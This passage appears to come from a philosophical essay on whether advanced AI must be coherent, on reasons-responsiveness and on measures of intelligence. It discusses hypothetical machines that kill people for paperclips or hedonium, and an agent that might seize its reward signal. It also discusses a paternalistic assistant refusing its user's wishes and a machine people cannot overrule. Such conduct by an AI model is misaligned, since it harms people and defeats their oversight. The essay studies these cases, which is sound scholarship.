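Some philosophers have suggested that this exposure to loss is what all kinds of incoherence have in common. Akrasia doesn't seem to fit, since there is no obvious way to make money from someone who believes she ought to exercise but does not intend to. Others think the losses only reveal the irrationality. The collector's preferences already conflicted before anyone offered her a trade, and she may never meet anyone who knows them well enough to exploit them.

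### Whether advanced AI has to become coherent

Some writers on AI have used money pumps to predict how advanced machines will behave. They argue that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will not be exploitable. They conclude that such an AI will act like an expected utility maximizer. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents theorems about coherence as one reason to expect agents of this kind.

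The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. If a machine values only paperclips and values each one equally, it will choose a 50 percent chance of 300 paperclips (an average of 150) over a guaranteed 100.

The best-known theorem in this area is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It states that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

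- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to one that gives B or C, provided that the chance of C is the same in both and is less than 1.
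- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Connecting the two requires a further argument that agents who break the axioms can be led into losses, and such arguments rest on assumptions that may be false. Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom.

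An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only the first, which is indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Completeness can look trivial because an agent with such a gap still has to do something when faced with the two options.

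Preferential gaps seem to make an agent exploitable. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar. She can trade both for the album because she doesn't prefer them to it. Then she trades the album for the egg alone. She has lost a dollar without ever acting against a preference.

Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, she will not accept the egg without it, so she keeps the album. The policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can work out in advance what she would do later. Having no preference between two options does not oblige her to trade one for the other, so an exploiter cannot count on her accepting whichever exchange is most profitable for the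 exploiter.

Thornley's policy would also stop the collector's losses, but she would have to keep the clock even though she prefers the vase. After two exchanges she has turned down the lamp, which she prefers to the vase, so the policy forbids her to take the vase back. The policy therefore suits people with gaps in their preferences much better than people whose preferences run in a circle.

Gaps in preferences may be worth keeping. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting data to align AI systems with human values, which always makes people say which of two alternatives they prefer. Someone who finds the alternatives incomparable cannot say so, and can therefore look less than rational despite being perfectly rational.

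johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, answered the charge that there are no such theorems by presenting one for a very simple world. The current state of this world and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and the theorem concerns how the agent values the state at some final time.

Whether behaviour counts as incoherent depends on what the agent is allowed to value. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. If an agent may care about the whole course of events, almost any behaviour could be what it wants. The collector, for instance, may have enjoyed the exchanges. Considering only final states rules out such explanations, but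 we cannot assume that a real machine will care only about how things end.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2025) also rejects the argument, though he grants more of it than Thornley does. He accepts that there are exploitation arguments for the other three axioms but finds none for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, however tiny, which may be unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

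Bales also doubts that avoiding exploitation would be worth the cost to a machine. An exploiter has to know the machine's preferences and be in a position to offer the right trades, and could often cheat it more easily by feeding it false information. Perfect coherence, meanwhile, can take an enormous amount of computation. Some successful organizations get by without it. Suppose three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z:

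- Alice prefers Z to X and X to Y.
- Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

A company's board of three directors can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even if every director's own preferences are coherent. The board's preferences are then circular, yet companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets.

Bales thinks a weaker claim is defensible, namely that pressure to make AI more capable will tend to push it closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems about right, since a machine that kept paying for trades that left it where it started would be a poor product, and its developers would probably fix it. But even the stronger claim would not count against the paperclip maximizer, which already satisfies the axioms. Developers could remove every cycle from a machine's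 preferences without making it care about people.

### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Suppose someone tells a man that his intentions do not fit his beliefs, and he replies, "So what?" Kolodny pressed this question in his 2005 article *Why Be Rational?* Answering that rationality requires the man to be coherent is not enough. John Brunero observes in *Rationality and Normativity* that fashion also has requirements, such as not wearing socks with sandals, but someone out for a walk in both might reasonably wonder why he should care.

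The challenge is about coherence, not about responding to reasons, because nobody needs a further reason to do what there is already reason to do. (Whether responding to reasons is also a kind of rationality is a separate dispute.) Becoming coherent doesn't always do any good. Brunero imagines that he believes he ought to exercise but doesn't intend to, and that his wise doctor has strictly forbidden it. Forming the intention would make him coherent but probably worse off. Coherence doesn't seem valuable for its own sake either. People who list the good things in life mention friendship, pleasure and justice, but seldom coherence.

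Kolodny adds that people don't usually form beliefs for the sake of coherence. A shopper who sees a "closed" sign concludes from it that the shop is closed, without checking which answer would best fit her other beliefs.

Broome did much to work out what rationality requires, but he has not established that there is always a reason to do what it requires. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) looked for a satisfactory argument that there is and could not find one. In his comment on the philosopher Joseph Raz, he called himself agnostic on the question.

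Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence seems like such a serious fault. According to his transparency account, when rationality requires someone to have an attitude, that person already believes there are conclusive reasons for it. Ava believes she has conclusive reasons to extinguish human life, so the pressure to intend it feels to her like the pressure of those reasons, even though she may have none.

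Jason Bridges (2009) argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. One difficulty is that people also criticize incoherence in others. An onlooker who thinks Ava's belief is mad is not moved by her supposed reasons, yet can still see that her attitudes conflict. The account is also hard to apply to people who contradict themselves but have no beliefs about reasons. Jonathan Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, compares the account with the alternative view that rationality requires people to do what they would have conclusive reason to do if their beliefs were true.

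A more radical response denies that coherence is a separate requirement. On this view, whenever a person's attitudes clash, at least one of them already conflicts with the person's reasons, and that conflict is the only fault. Brunero replies with two cases adapted from Kant. A physician intends to cure a patient, and a murderer intends to poison a victim. Both get distracted and do not intend to prepare what they know they need. The physician ought to intend to prepare the medicine, while the murderer ought to drop the plan, so they have failed to respond to their reasons in different ways. But they have obviously also made the same mistake, and the requirement of means-end coherence explains what it is.

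Brunero's cases make it hard to give up the coherence requirement, but they don't settle Kolodny's question of whether there is a reason to obey it, since two people can break the same rule even if neither has a reason to follow it. If Kolodny is right that there is no such reason, the paperclip maximizer's perfect coherence is no more to its credit than compliance with any other rule it has no reason to follow. If he is wrong, the maximizer has a reason to be coherent, but it can comply and still make paperclips.

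### Why coherent agents can fail

Coherence does not guarantee success. Broome gives the example of a woman who intends to drink the liquid in a glass, which could be gin or petrol. He argues in *Practical reason* that she is equally rational in both cases as long as nothing in her mind differs between them, although she will fare worse if the liquid is petrol.

A machine can also have coherent attitudes and fail to achieve its goal. A paperclip maximizer might be certain that paperclips grow from wire planted in damp soil, so it buys land, plants and waters wire, and guards the fields. It never makes a paperclip, even though its beliefs are consistent and it intends every means it believes necessary.

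Experience should eventually correct it, but coherence alone does not guarantee that. The standard rule for learning from evidence, conditionalization, tells an agent to replace its old credence in a hypothesis H with its credence in H given the evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If the machine starts with a credence of exactly 1 in its theory of wire, H, then P(H and E) equals P(E) for any evidence E it thought possible, so its credence in H stays at 1. It will still be certain of the theory after a thousand failed harvests, and will attribute the failures to a problem with the soil.

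An incoherent agent can also do better than a coherent one. Suppose it is going to rain. One forecaster has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and 0.11 that it won't, which breaks the laws of probability because the two add up to more than 1. Another has credences of 0.1 and 0.9, which obey those laws. The incoherent forecaster's credences are more accurate, so they are a better guide to whether to take an umbrella.

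*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a formula for how much a forecaster who bets can lose through one kind of incoherence, in which its present probabilities differ from the ones it expects to have after learning more. Let D be the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities for any one event. Under the paper's betting rules, the largest share of the forecaster's wealth that an opponent can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), so a gap of 0.25 puts 20 percent at risk. This is a serious weakness if such an opponent exists, but it does not show that either set of probabilities is a bad guide to what will happen.

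## Judging an agent by its response to reasons

Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting brings her no pleasure and serves no other worthwhile purpose, and it takes time she could spend on something better. She knows she has to keep track of the number, but she can't be bothered to. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, find two faults in her. She doesn't intend the means to her end, which is incoherent, and she has no good reason to count grass. If she started keeping track, she would be coherent, but Fogal and Worsnip would still call her seriously irrational for devoting herself to something so worthless.

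The coherent Talia is a harmless human version of the paperclip maximizer. She need not be wrong about any ordinary fact, and none of her plans conflict. The only thing she might lack is substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to the normative reasons one has. Whether she lacks it depends partly on what it takes to have a reason.

### Reasons within an agent's reach

Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat it, yet Lois isn't irrational if she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from Broome, who argues that rationality cannot consist in responding to reasons. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it requires responding only to the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available. Lois has no evidence of salmonella, so she isn't ignoring any reason available to her.

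Fogal and Worsnip refine the point with an example of two people who drink petrol, believing it to be gin and tonic. One ordered a gin and tonic from a barman and was served petrol that looks and smells just like it. The other found the glass in a mechanic's garage, and it smells of petrol. What each has reason to do depends on whether we go by the facts, their evidence or their beliefs.

| What the reasons depend on | Petrol served in the bar | Petrol found in the garage |
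|---|---|---|
| The facts | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| The drinker's evidence | Drink | Don't drink |
| The drinker's beliefs | Drink | Drink |

Drinking seems irrational in the garage but not in the bar, and only the row for evidence fits that judgement.

The philosopher Errol Lord changes the fish story. A waiter tells Lois about the salmonella, but a renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless to people, so she eats the fish. She knows the fact that counts against eating it, yet she still seems rational. Lord concludes that knowing a fact is not enough to possess it as a reason. One must also know how to use it as a reason, which he thinks involves being disposed to act on it.

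Fogal and Worsnip reply with the case of Lewis, who also hears about the salmonella and eats the fish. He thinks bacteria are natural and so can't hurt people, even though spoiled food has made him ill before and he knows scientists disagree. Lewis is no more disposed than Lois to stop eating, so Lord's condition excuses him too. It would even excuse a flat-earther who only becomes surer when he hears from scientists. But people with no tendency to follow the evidence seem more irrational than others.

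Fogal and Worsnip have a simpler explanation of why Lois is innocent. They take the reason against eating the fish to be a cluster of facts, including that the fish contains salmonella and that salmonella is dangerous. Lois has misleading evidence about the danger. Lewis has good evidence of both facts and disregards some of it.

If Lord is right, a paperclip maximizer with no tendency to treat human suffering as a reason does not possess it as a reason, and so is not irrational in ignoring it. If Fogal and Worsnip are right, its indifference does not excuse it. Ignorance still could, but a superintelligence would know that people need the hospital it is demolishing for steel. It could be ignorant only of the fact that this matters. Perhaps someone with misleading evidence about morality could be excused for not knowing that, but a machine that had read most of what people have written about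 ethics would have little excuse.

### Seeing a reason and acting on it

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. A smoker who can't see that lung cancer counts against smoking has a problem with receptivity, while one who sees this but can't stop has a problem with reactivity.

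Müller and Cannon cite the book when they discuss how people reflect on their goals. They describe a standard account of moral responsibility that has two conditions, one about what the person should have known and one about control. The control condition is that the person was responsive to reasons for and against the action, including moral reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognizing reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). A responsible person must recognize reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. But she only has to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation, because they think this shows that she can act on other such reasons too. The paperclip maximizer might well pass this test of reactivity, since it would stop building a factory if the ground were too soft. It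 is harder to say whether it is receptive to moral reasons.

Even if the machine passed both tests, people would not be safe from it. Fischer and Ravizza want to know who deserves praise or blame, and a murderer can deserve blame because he was able to respond to the reasons against killing and didn't. For reflection to prevent a catastrophe, a machine would have to actually respond to its reasons, not just be able to. Whether knowing a moral truth would move a machine at all depends on how its goals work.

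Häggström adds a distinction that helps with receptivity. An AI may be able to consider whether a claim is true without being able to conclude that it is. More intelligence should make it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for instance, because intelligence includes not believing falsehoods. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player and ask why it couldn't realize that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström agrees that it could consider this claim, but if "negative utility" just means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false and a superintelligence would not believe it.

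Müller and Cannon presumably meant that killing everyone would be bad, whatever the machine wants. Häggström also considers this reading and says it requires a standard of value that does not depend on the machine's goal. Receptivity to moral reasons therefore can't depend on intelligence alone, because there must also be such a standard for the machine to recognize.

### How coherence and response to reasons are related

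Broome, and Scanlon in a 1998 book, hold that rationality consists entirely of coherence. They accept that people have reasons, and that it matters whether people respond to them, but they don't call this rationality. Broome argues, as in his case of the gin and the petrol, from the principle that people's rationality depends only on what is in their minds. If Lois had a twin with exactly the same thoughts and experiences, but whose fish was safe, the twins would have to be equally rational, yet only Lois would have a decisive reason not to eat her fish. Broome therefore denies that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons.

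On this view, the coherent paperclip maximizer is fully rational, though Broome could still say that it ought to stop.

Kiesewetter, in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, replies that responding to reasons also depends only on the mind. This is plausible if the reasons depend on evidence, because the twins have the same evidence and therefore the same reasons. Fogal and Worsnip add that Broome's use of "rational" is too narrow for beliefs. People call flat-earthers irrational without checking whether their beliefs contradict one another. Broome himself judges a belief by its reasons in a passage that Fogal and Worsnip quote, where he says there is nothing irrational about a certain false belief, because good evidence supports it.

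Ralph Wedgwood thinks that coherence and responsiveness to reasons are equivalent standards. A person's evidence depends on her mental states, such as what she sees and remembers. Someone who believes against her evidence therefore has mental states that clash, and Wedgwood counts this as a kind of incoherence. If he is right, a paperclip maximizer that ignores reasons its evidence makes available is incoherent, even though it meets all the usual coherence requirements.

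Fogal and Worsnip think this uses the word too broadly. They imagine two people in August 2020 who are each 95 percent confident that Joe Biden will be the next president, which is more confidence than the evidence justifies. One has overestimated the strength of the evidence, while the other thinks it doesn't justify 95 percent confidence but remains that confident anyway. Only the second person's confidence conflicts with her own judgment of the evidence. Likewise, a machine that overrates paperclips differs from one that judges them worthless but keeps making them, and calling both incoherent would hide that difference.

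Kiesewetter and Lord try to explain coherence in terms of reasons. They suggest that attitudes are incoherent when, whatever the situation, at least one of them lacks sufficient support from the agent's reasons. Nobody's evidence could support believing both that it is raining and that it isn't, so anyone who believes both must be wrong to believe one of them.

The difficulty is that reasons sometimes leave people a choice. Suppose a woman can reasonably either go to the supermarket or stay at home, and knows that she can get there only by bike. It is fine for her to intend to go. It is also fine for her not to intend to get on her bike, since she may stay at home. But if she intends to go and doesn't intend to get on the bike, she is incoherent, even though each attitude has enough support on its own. Lord and Kolodny answer that deciding to go can change her reasons, so that she now has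 to get on the bike. But this lets a decision create a reason, which looks a lot like the bootstrapping that Broome objected to.

Kiesewetter's theory also implies that a paperclip maximizer is not irrational to intend to demolish a hospital. In his 2017 book he says that failing to respond to reasons is irrational only when the agent's attitudes guarantee the failure. Intending to demolish a hospital doesn't guarantee such a failure, because there is surely some possible situation in which demolishing one would be right, perhaps to stop a fire from spreading through a city. The machine's final goal may still be irrational. Kiesewetter thinks no possible evidence could support the attitude of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and one could say the same of valuing paperclips above everything else for their own sake.

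Michael Smith and Julia Markovits try to explain reasons in terms of coherence. Roughly, an agent has a reason to do something if it would want to do it after removing all incoherence from its attitudes. If a fully coherent paperclip maximizer would still want only paperclips, it has no reason to spare anyone, and it passes both tests. If coherence would lead every agent to care about people, the maximizer is incoherent and has a reason to stop.

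Markovits argues that coherence does lead to valuing humanity. Someone who values flossing must value healthy teeth, because healthy teeth make flossing worthwhile. She must then value avoiding pain or living longer, then herself, and finally humanity. Markovits thinks a similar chain starts from any end a person might have.

Worsnip replies in *Immorality and Irrationality* that these combinations look incoherent only because we already think healthy teeth are the only good reason to floss. Someone who valued flossing for its own sake would be very odd, but she wouldn't contradict herself. Worsnip thinks we should be able to tell whether attitudes cohere without deciding which of them are backed by good reasons. By this test, the paperclip maximizer can coherently value anything for its own sake. It values steel for the sake of paperclips, and it values paperclips for their own sake.

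Fogal and Worsnip hold that coherence and responsiveness to reasons are both real standards of rationality and that neither reduces to the other. They compare two brothers, Tom and Tim, each of whom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom has tried to fly several times and failed, and he believes that he can't, while Tim believes that he can. A single standard would miss part of the comparison between them. Tim is less rational than Tom in one way, because he has an extra belief that goes against the evidence, but more rational in another, because his beliefs fit together.

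On Fogal and Worsnip's view, the paperclip maximizer can be as coherent as possible and still be badly irrational. This seems the best of the proposals, because it lets us say everything about the machine that the others do while keeping the criticisms separate. It doesn't establish that the machine has any reason to stop making paperclips, though. That depends on whether morality gives reasons to agents that don't care about it.

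### Worsnip on immorality and irrationality

Worsnip concludes that gross immorality is always substantively irrational but need not be incoherent. He calls an action grossly immoral when the moral considerations against it are strong enough to outweigh everything in its favour. He makes an exception for people who, through no fault of their own, do not know what morality demands.

Much of the paper deals with well-known arguments that morality does not give everyone reasons. One comes from Philippa Foot, who compared morality with etiquette in an essay of 1972. By the rules of etiquette, people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to people who don't care about it, but that doesn't give them a reason to follow it. Foot thought the same was true of morality. As Worsnip reconstructs it, her argument runs as follows:

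1. If everyone had reasons to do what morality requires, it would always be irrational to act immorally.
2. It is not always irrational to act immorally. An irrational person defeats his own purposes, and a villain need not do that.
3. So not everyone has reasons to do what morality requires.

The argument has the same flaw as the one about Maria's savings and the river bank. A villain who ignores his reasons is irrational in that he fails to respond to them, so premise 1 must use "irrational" to mean "unresponsive to reasons". Premise 2 is about people who defeat their own purposes, which is a kind of incoherence. If "irrational" means "unresponsive to reasons" throughout, Foot gives no argument for premise 2. If it means "incoherent" throughout, premise 1 is doubtful, because people can ignore reasons without being incoherent.

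Worsnip finds the same mistake in Bernard Williams, who thought that a person's reasons must connect with something that already motivates them. Williams said that we can call a man cruel or selfish, but that it is "bluff" to call him irrational when his cruelty conflicts with nothing he cares about. A cruel man may be perfectly coherent, but that doesn't show that he is responding to his reasons.

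Williams also argued that if a man has a reason to be kind that does not depend on his motives, then rational deliberation should be able to make him want to be kind, whatever he wanted before. But Williams thought deliberation has to start from something one already wants, so he concluded that there are no such reasons.

Worsnip asks what "rational" means here. If rational deliberation only removes incoherence, someone who believes in such reasons need not expect it to make the man kind. If it also includes noticing one's reasons and responding to them, it could produce a new motive, and Williams would have to show that this is impossible rather than assume it. The same distinction applies to a paperclip maximizer that deliberates about its goal. Making its attitudes more coherent gives us no grounds to expect it to want anything else.

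Worsnip supports the distinction with the case of Ben, who eats meat. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Ben wants to avoid doing wrong and knows that eating meat contributes to suffering, but he believes, without justification, that animal suffering has little moral weight. Even philosophers who tie reasons to desires should agree that Ben has a reason to stop, since he wants to do the right thing. Yet in one sense he clearly isn't irrational, which can be explained by the coherence of his attitudes but not by his reasons.

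Some philosophers accept that everyone has moral reasons but say that ignoring them isn't irrational. Worsnip replies that people readily call it irrational to ignore evidence, or the effects of one's choices on one's own future, and he sees no good reason to treat morality differently. Ben, like the flat-earther, knows the relevant fact but fails to see how strongly it counts.

This is a good answer to Foot and Williams, but Worsnip does not claim to have proved that morality gives everyone reasons. He argues that we should accept that it does unless someone can explain why moral requirements would not come with reasons. He acknowledges other arguments against this view, and that at least one does not depend on confusing the two kinds of rationality. A philosopher who believes that all reasons depend on desires can still say that the paperclip maximizer has no reason to spare us.

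### Whether a ruthless machine is fully intelligent

Worsnip writes about rationality in general and doesn't discuss AI. But critics of the argument for catastrophe might claim that a ruthless machine is not fully intelligent, and the same distinction applies to that claim.

If Worsnip is right about morality, a machine that kills people for steel fails to respond to decisive reasons, so it falls short of any standard of intelligence that requires responding to such reasons. It may still plan well and be consistent, because bad planning and self-contradiction are different kinds of failure.

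Someone defending the argument for catastrophe could make the opposite mistake, reasoning that the machine defeats none of its own purposes, so it is not irrational and therefore has no reason to stop. This is Foot's argument about a villain, applied to a machine.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want to include response to reasons in intelligence. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model in AI. In that model, people give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. This can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell proposes that machines should instead try to work out what people want and remain uncertain about it. An uncertain machine has an incentive to ask before acting and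 to let people switch it off.

Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but does not go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. They want machines to reason about which ends are good. In their view, a machine that fails to do what there is good normative reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is or well it satisfies human preferences. They are not asking for the kind of freedom that Kant thought morality requires, which machines may never have.

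The definition is more plausible if it covers only reasons that the machine's evidence makes available, as the salmonella case suggests. A doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug because someone switched the labels has not done what there was good reason to do, but the mistake is not evidence about the doctor's intelligence.

The best argument for such a definition is that we already judge intelligence partly by response to reasons. We would not consider a machine highly intelligent if it remained certain that paperclips grow from wire after a thousand failed attempts to grow them. Evidence is a reason for belief, so even people who think of intelligence as purely instrumental expect a highly intelligent machine to respond to one kind of reason. They need to explain why reasons for having a goal should not count as well.

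The definition of intelligence also matters in practice, because developers who want to build intelligent machines tend to work towards whatever they mean by the word. Wright and Sparks say that building more sophisticated machines for pointless ends is not necessarily progress in AI research. A definition that reflected this might direct the research towards something better.

On the other side, evidence is special because a machine that ignores it will do worse at almost anything it tries to do. A paperclip maximizer that ignores the reasons against making paperclips, however, will usually be no worse at making them. So to predict what a machine can achieve, we need to know how well it responds to evidence, but not whether its goal is good.

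The more demanding definition would also be hard to apply. Suppose two engineers agree on everything a machine can do and everything it wants, but one believes that all reasons depend on desires and the other agrees with Worsnip. They could disagree about whether the machine is superintelligent, and no further test of the machine would settle this, because they would first have to resolve an old dispute in moral philosophy.

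There may be no single answer. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes researchers who see intelligence as one universal capacity from those who see it as many capacities that no single measure can capture. A pluralist could assess skill at reaching goals and response to reasons separately, without deciding which is the real intelligence. This seems better than combining them when judging whether a machine is dangerous, because a low combined score might mean either that the machine is incompetent or that it is extremely competent and has a terrible goal.

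### How an agent that responds to reasons could be dangerous

A machine that responded to its reasons might still not be safe, because not all reasons are moral ones. People have reasons to look after their health and finish their projects, and a machine might have similar reasons of its own. Sometimes these conflict with morality, and philosophers disagree about whether moral considerations always outweigh them. Worsnip takes no position on this and limits his conclusion to gross immorality, which he defines as the kind in which moral considerations do outweigh other reasons. If other reasons sometimes outweigh moral ones, a machine could respond perfectly to its reasons and still do something morally wrong.

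A machine that responds to reasons could also have misleading evidence. Suppose it controls a dam, and forged reports convince it that everyone has left the valley below. It opens the gates to save the dam, and people drown. Like Lois, it has responded correctly to the reasons available to it.

More disturbingly, the right thing to do might be very bad for humans. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments, for example within an evolutionary framework, that human extinction is ethically the best solution. They don't advocate extinction, and they point out that it might not involve harming anyone. But they think a superintelligent being might reach this conclusion, and that if it were correct, we should probably not call the outcome a risk.

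They also say that nobody who warns of existential risk holds that extinction would be ethically best but that, as a human, one is sad about it. Häggström answers that Bostrom came very close to this in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, were the objectively correct morality. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so we would all die.

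The machine in this story is nothing like the paperclip maximizer by this section's standard, because it responds to the strongest reasons there are, yet people would die in both cases. Anyone who thinks this outcome is obviously wrong may take it as an objection to hedonistic utilitarianism, as many philosophers would. But we would still need to know which morality is correct, and what it implies for us, before we could count on a machine that acted on it.

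Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium and keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for ourselves. About a hundred billion galaxies would be devoted to pleasure, while humans and other animals could flourish in ours for billions of years.

A machine that responded perfectly to reasons would probably disagree. If hedonistic utilitarianism is correct and moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, the pleasure that one more galaxy could hold is a decisive reason to convert it too. The preserve would be secure only if people had some say over the machine's goal, or if they had reasons of their own that morality did not outweigh. Häggström describes the first case as a dilemma for the designers, who would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

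Even a machine with a much kinder morality might be hard to control. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, imagine a man, Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects his relationships. His preferences are perfectly consistent. An assistant that accepted his preferences without question would help him get richer. An assistant built on Aristotle's idea of rationality, which includes choosing good ends, would conclude that he really needs the right amount of money for a good life, and might refuse to help him get more.

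Sparks and Wright acknowledge that this looks paternalistic. They reply that only humans can have human virtues such as courage and compassion, and that these virtues help people to see what is good. A machine trying to learn what is good for people could therefore never simply ignore what people do and believe. They think this helps with the worry about control but does not fully answer the one about paternalism, since Ebenezer may have a right to make his own mistakes.

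It can be good for a machine not to always do what people want. Sparks and Wright point out that slavery would be wrong even if everyone in the world, including the slaves, thought it permissible. A machine that responded to reasons could refuse to help maintain slavery, while one that only satisfied preferences might not. But the first machine could also refuse when people were right and it was mistaken, and they might then have difficulty overruling it.

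## Judging an agent by optimization power

A machine's ability to achieve its goals mostly determines how hard it would be to overrule. Most writers on AI risk therefore judge machines by this ability, or optimization power. Two formulas for measuring it help show what this standard requires of an agent and what it leaves out.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence before writing their own. Alfred Binet, who helped to invent the intelligence test, thought the fundamental faculty of intelligence was judgement, or good sense. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, which might be good grades for one person and success at basketball for another. Legg and Hutter kept what they thought such definitions share, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range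 of environments. Sternberg would probably accept this definition, but Binet might not, because we don't usually say people have good sense if they are brilliant at getting things that aren't worth having.

The exact version of the definition uses a model in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The guess is the action and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round.

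An agent's score takes three steps to work out:

1. For each environment, find V, the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.
2. Find K, the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Multiply V by 2^(−K), so that each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
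3. Add up the results for all computable environments.

Score = sum of 2^(−K) × V

Three of the infinitely many environments are enough to show how the formula works. In the button game, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the alternating game, pressing a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third environment is chess. One agent is a chess program that wins every game but presses buttons at random, which earns it half the available reward in the first two environments. The other is a simple learner that soon learns both button games but loses every game of chess. The complexity values are invented, and the one for chess is far too low.

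| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alternating game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |

- Chess program: (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/8 × 0.5) + (1/16 × 1) = 0.25
- Learner: (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/16 × 0) = 0.30

The learner is more intelligent by this measure. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that just keeps statistics on what each action has earned. A longer memory raises an agent's score, and so does planning. They describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns much more than resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom.

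The result for the two toy agents depends on the weights. If all three environments counted equally, the chess program would win, with an average of 0.67 against 0.53. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and an intelligence test would mark them right. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well, and its next number is 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition, and without it there is no obvious reason to prefer these weights to others.

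Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, not a practical test. They don't know how well a human would score, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

### Yudkowsky's measure in bits

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) treat Legg's formula as only a first step towards measuring optimization power. The formula covers agents that maximize a reward signal, and such an agent might seize control of the signal instead of doing what its designers wanted to reward. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, tries to increase the number of actual paperclips, not a sensor's count of them. The formula also leaves out the physical limits on the agent's own computation and the resources that computation uses.

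In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) scores an agent using only a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them. He counts the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one the agent got, and divides by the total number of outcomes. A smaller share means more optimization power.

Bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

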